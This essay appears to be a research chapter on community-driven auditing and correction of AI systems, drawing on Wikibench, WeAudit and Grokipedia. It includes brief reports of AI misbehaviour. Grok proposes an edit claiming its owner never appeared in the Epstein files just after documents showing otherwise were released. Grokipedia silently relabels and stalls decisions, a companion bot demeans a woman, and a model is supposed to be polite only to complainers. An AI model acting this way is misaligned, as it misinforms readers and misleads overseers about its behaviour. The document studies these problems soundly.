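Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. One editor saw nothing wrong with adding a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee. A participant from Singapore had noted that the picture showed a company logo and broke copyright, and the first editor then agreed that the edit was damaging. A majority vote among people who didn't know the product could easily have labelled the edit as not damaging.

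To check Wikibench's labels, Kuo and colleagues took 33 edits whose labels differed from those in an older system, where one person labelled each edit alone. Five other editors discussed these edits without seeing either set of labels, and their conclusions tended to match Wikibench's. This supports labelling by discussion over labelling alone, although the sample is small and all the judges were Wikipedia editors.

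The dataset also changed which of two AI programs looked better. The older program had learned from people's explicit judgements of damage, and the newer one from which edits other editors reverted. The newer program's developers had tested it on reverts and found that it usually did better. On Wikibench's labels, the older program gave a damaging edit a higher risk score than a harmless one 84% of the time, compared with 79% for the newer program.

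In one case, the newer program flagged a harmless edit that a vandal had reverted. The edit had been an attempt to repair the page. A chatbot company that treats every low rating as proof of a bad reply could make a similar mistake. The older program had an advantage in this test because it had learned from the same kind of label the test used.

The participants could also change the project's rules. After arguing about whether too many links damage an article, they rewrote the definition of damage. They also added a statement that the dataset was not a representative sample of Wikipedia's edits. Bad edits were overrepresented because the participants had mostly been looking for them.

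Wikibench cost little. Participants were offered $150 each, or about $2.40 for each edit in the dataset, and some declined the money. Its labels are also easy to undo because they are used only to test programs, not to train them. If editors change their minds about an edit, they can correct the label and recalculate the scores. A chatbot company could likewise use disputed corrections as test cases and train only on corrections that reviewers had settled.

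### Auditing a model together

Wikipedia's editors already had shared pages and habits of discussion, which chatbot users lack. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a place where people without such pages or habits can report harmful images from an AI image generator. Users can compare the results of two requests side by side, then fill in a form describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. Reports go to a forum where others can comment.

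The comparisons helped people notice harms. One participant thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they appeared next to pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. A companion app could similarly show how the same character replies to a man and a woman who type the same message.

Forty-five students at an American university used WeAudit and produced 164 reports. Deng and colleagues then paid 84 people to check the reports, and on average about 80% of the checkers understood why the reporter had found the images harmful. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm but most checkers didn't. The researchers suspect that the reporters in these cases came from marginalised groups with few members among the checkers.

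Ten professional evaluators of generative AI reviewed the results and found the explanations useful. Several wanted to prioritize reports that had surprised other users, partly because such harms might attract bad publicity. That would help with shocking images but could leave a familiar insult at the bottom of the list, because women who have heard it all their lives won't be surprised by it.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) add AI agents to this kind of work. The agents suggest situations to test, point out possible failures, draft the user's report and combine findings for the company's staff. This could save volunteers a lot of typing. But if people mainly follow the agents' suggestions, they may mostly find harms a model can already detect.

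### When an AI decides which edits to accept

Grokipedia gives an AI the final decision on corrections. The company xAI launched this encyclopedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by its chatbot, Grok. A reader can highlight a passage, propose a change and give a source, but only Grok can edit the article. In *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News* (Savage, 2026), an experienced Wikipedia editor who had made more than 100 suggestions described the process as trying to persuade the AI to change its mind.

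Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions. An analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reported in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), found that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and about two-thirds of its own. By then Grok was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions. In one case, Grok suggested adding that Elon Musk, who owns the company, had never been mentioned in the Epstein files. It made this suggestion a day after the release of documents that mentioned him several times.

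DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, later examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. More than half of the human contributors had made only one suggestion, while 13 people had made 42.6% of human suggestions, one of them over 8,000. The logs don't include information about who these people are, so nobody can say whether they resemble Wikipedia's mostly male editors.

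For comparison, *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) found that users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, accepted 84% of about 3.9 million suggested edits. People whose suggestions were accepted had typically made 22 earlier suggestions, compared with five for people whose suggestions were rejected. Experience may improve people's suggestions, or reviewers may trust familiar names more. Grok's lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that it is stricter, because the two sites receive different suggestions.

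Grokipedia typically decided on suggestions in about three minutes, but its record of those decisions proved unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March 2026, the software could no longer find many of the passages that people had highlighted, and it relabelled previously accepted suggestions as "rejected". Nine of ten early suggestions about the actress Prunella Scales were then labelled rejected, although the article seemed to include their content.

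Decisions then stopped altogether around 24 April. DiResta and Robertson found 13,002 suggestions still waiting in August, and the company had given no explanation. Grok started processing suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

Grokipedia's public log is of limited use because its entries can change without explanation. Its users also have no higher authority to appeal to than the model whose writing is in dispute. If a chatbot company copied this system, a user who objected to a sexist reply would have to appeal to the model that wrote it. Companies may still be tempted to copy it, because an AI can review far more corrections than people can.

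### One companion correction from complaint to test

A better procedure for companions would borrow from several of these systems. The next table separates what exists from what would be new.

| Step | What exists | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and anonymisation | General permission to train, and software that removes names | Permission for each case |
| Case page and discussion | Pages for Wikipedia edits and AI images | Pages for companion replies |
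| Decision | Wikibench's agreed labels, and paid panels | A panel whose decision controls what the company trains on |
| Dataset version | Numbered copies of datasets | A notice telling users which version contains their case |
| Test after training | Comparisons of old and new models | A published test for each decided case |

Suppose the woman has just given "You're just a woman" a star. The app asks whether reviewers may see the exchange and shows her which lines it would share. She agrees but leaves out a message about her boss. Software replaces names and places, and a staff member checks the result.

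The company then opens a case page showing the model's version, the character's description, the exchange and her reason for objecting. She can tick a box to say that the harm concerns people like her, as WeAudit's users could. This gives reviewers some context without recording her age, race or sexuality. Staff link similar complaints to the same page so that reviewers don't have to discuss the same objection separately for each user.

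Anyone who has joined the review may comment for a week. One person points out that the character is a playboy and that anyone who read his description would expect old-fashioned opinions. Another replies that the woman had asked him to listen to her, and that she had no reason to expect contempt based on the description.

Twelve users chosen by lot then read the arguments and decide. They record their opinions before seeing one another's, because one Wikibench participant worried that less established editors would follow the "big guys". Under the written rule, a change needs eight votes, and the rule could also require bridging. Nine panellists vote to stop characters from making such remarks unless an adult user has enabled them. The page keeps the three dissenters' reasons.

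Engineers turn the decision into a training example that ranks a milder reply, still in the playboy's voice, above the insult. They add it to version 14 of the dataset. If the woman withdraws her consent or someone makes a good new argument before training, they can leave it out of version 15.

After training, testers try the new model in 200 conversations that resemble the case but were not in its training data. If the old model demeaned the user in 24 of them and the new one does so in two, the update has probably helped. The testers can't attribute the improvement to this decision alone unless they also train a model without it. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, since a model that demeans the user in 1.5% of such conversations has about a 5% chance of doing so in none of the 200.

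Some of the tests should use new accounts that have never complained, in case the model has learned to be polite only to users who complain. Others should check that the playboy can still flirt. The company then posts the results on the case page and tells the woman.

### Chats that are too private to publish

People tell companion chatbots things they wouldn't tell a spouse, so nobody should have to publish a chat to get a remark corrected. Removing names doesn't always hide who the user is, because a former partner might recognise them from an illness, a job and a turn of phrase.

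Wikibench's editors faced a milder version of this problem. Administrators hid some of the edits from public view after the editors had labelled them. The editors decided to drop these from the dataset because they wanted everyone to be able to inspect all of it. A companion chatbot company that followed the same rule would have to drop most of its cases.

The company could instead publish an invented conversation that raises the same issue. Researchers testing the Minion extension did something similar when they set up companion chatbots to reproduce conflicts from real complaints. A few panellists could see the original, with the user's consent and under a duty of confidentiality, while everyone else discussed the invented version. An outside auditor could compare a sample of the two to check that the company hasn't made its chatbot look better.

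Using an invented conversation protects users but is less accurate, since it may lose the link between an insult and something the user said weeks earlier. Some users will refuse even private review of their messages. The company could still count their low ratings without reading the messages, so staff would at least know which characters to test themselves.

### The forum's own regulars

A public review also attracts people who enjoy reviewing. Only 17 of WeAudit's 45 students commented on reports, and nine of them wrote at least 40 of the 62 comments. Most of these nine had submitted only one or two reports. Some people preferred discussing harms to searching for them. On a companion app, regular reviewers might be unusually patient, confident in writing and interested in arguments about sexism, so the review could replace one skewed group with another.

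Choosing the panel by lot limits the influence of people who comment often, because commenting more doesn't give anyone extra votes. Coordinated raters can distort any feedback channel, which is another reason not to let the people who file complaints decide them.

Regulars would still influence which cases reach the panel. WeAudit tried to broaden its users' interests by showing them which subjects had received few reports. Twelve of the 45 users said that seeing what others had explored encouraged them to look at neglected subjects, and one began searching for harms to disabled people as a result. Even so, race and gender accounted for 69% of the tags that described who was affected. The panel would therefore still need to review some randomly chosen replies that no one had reported.
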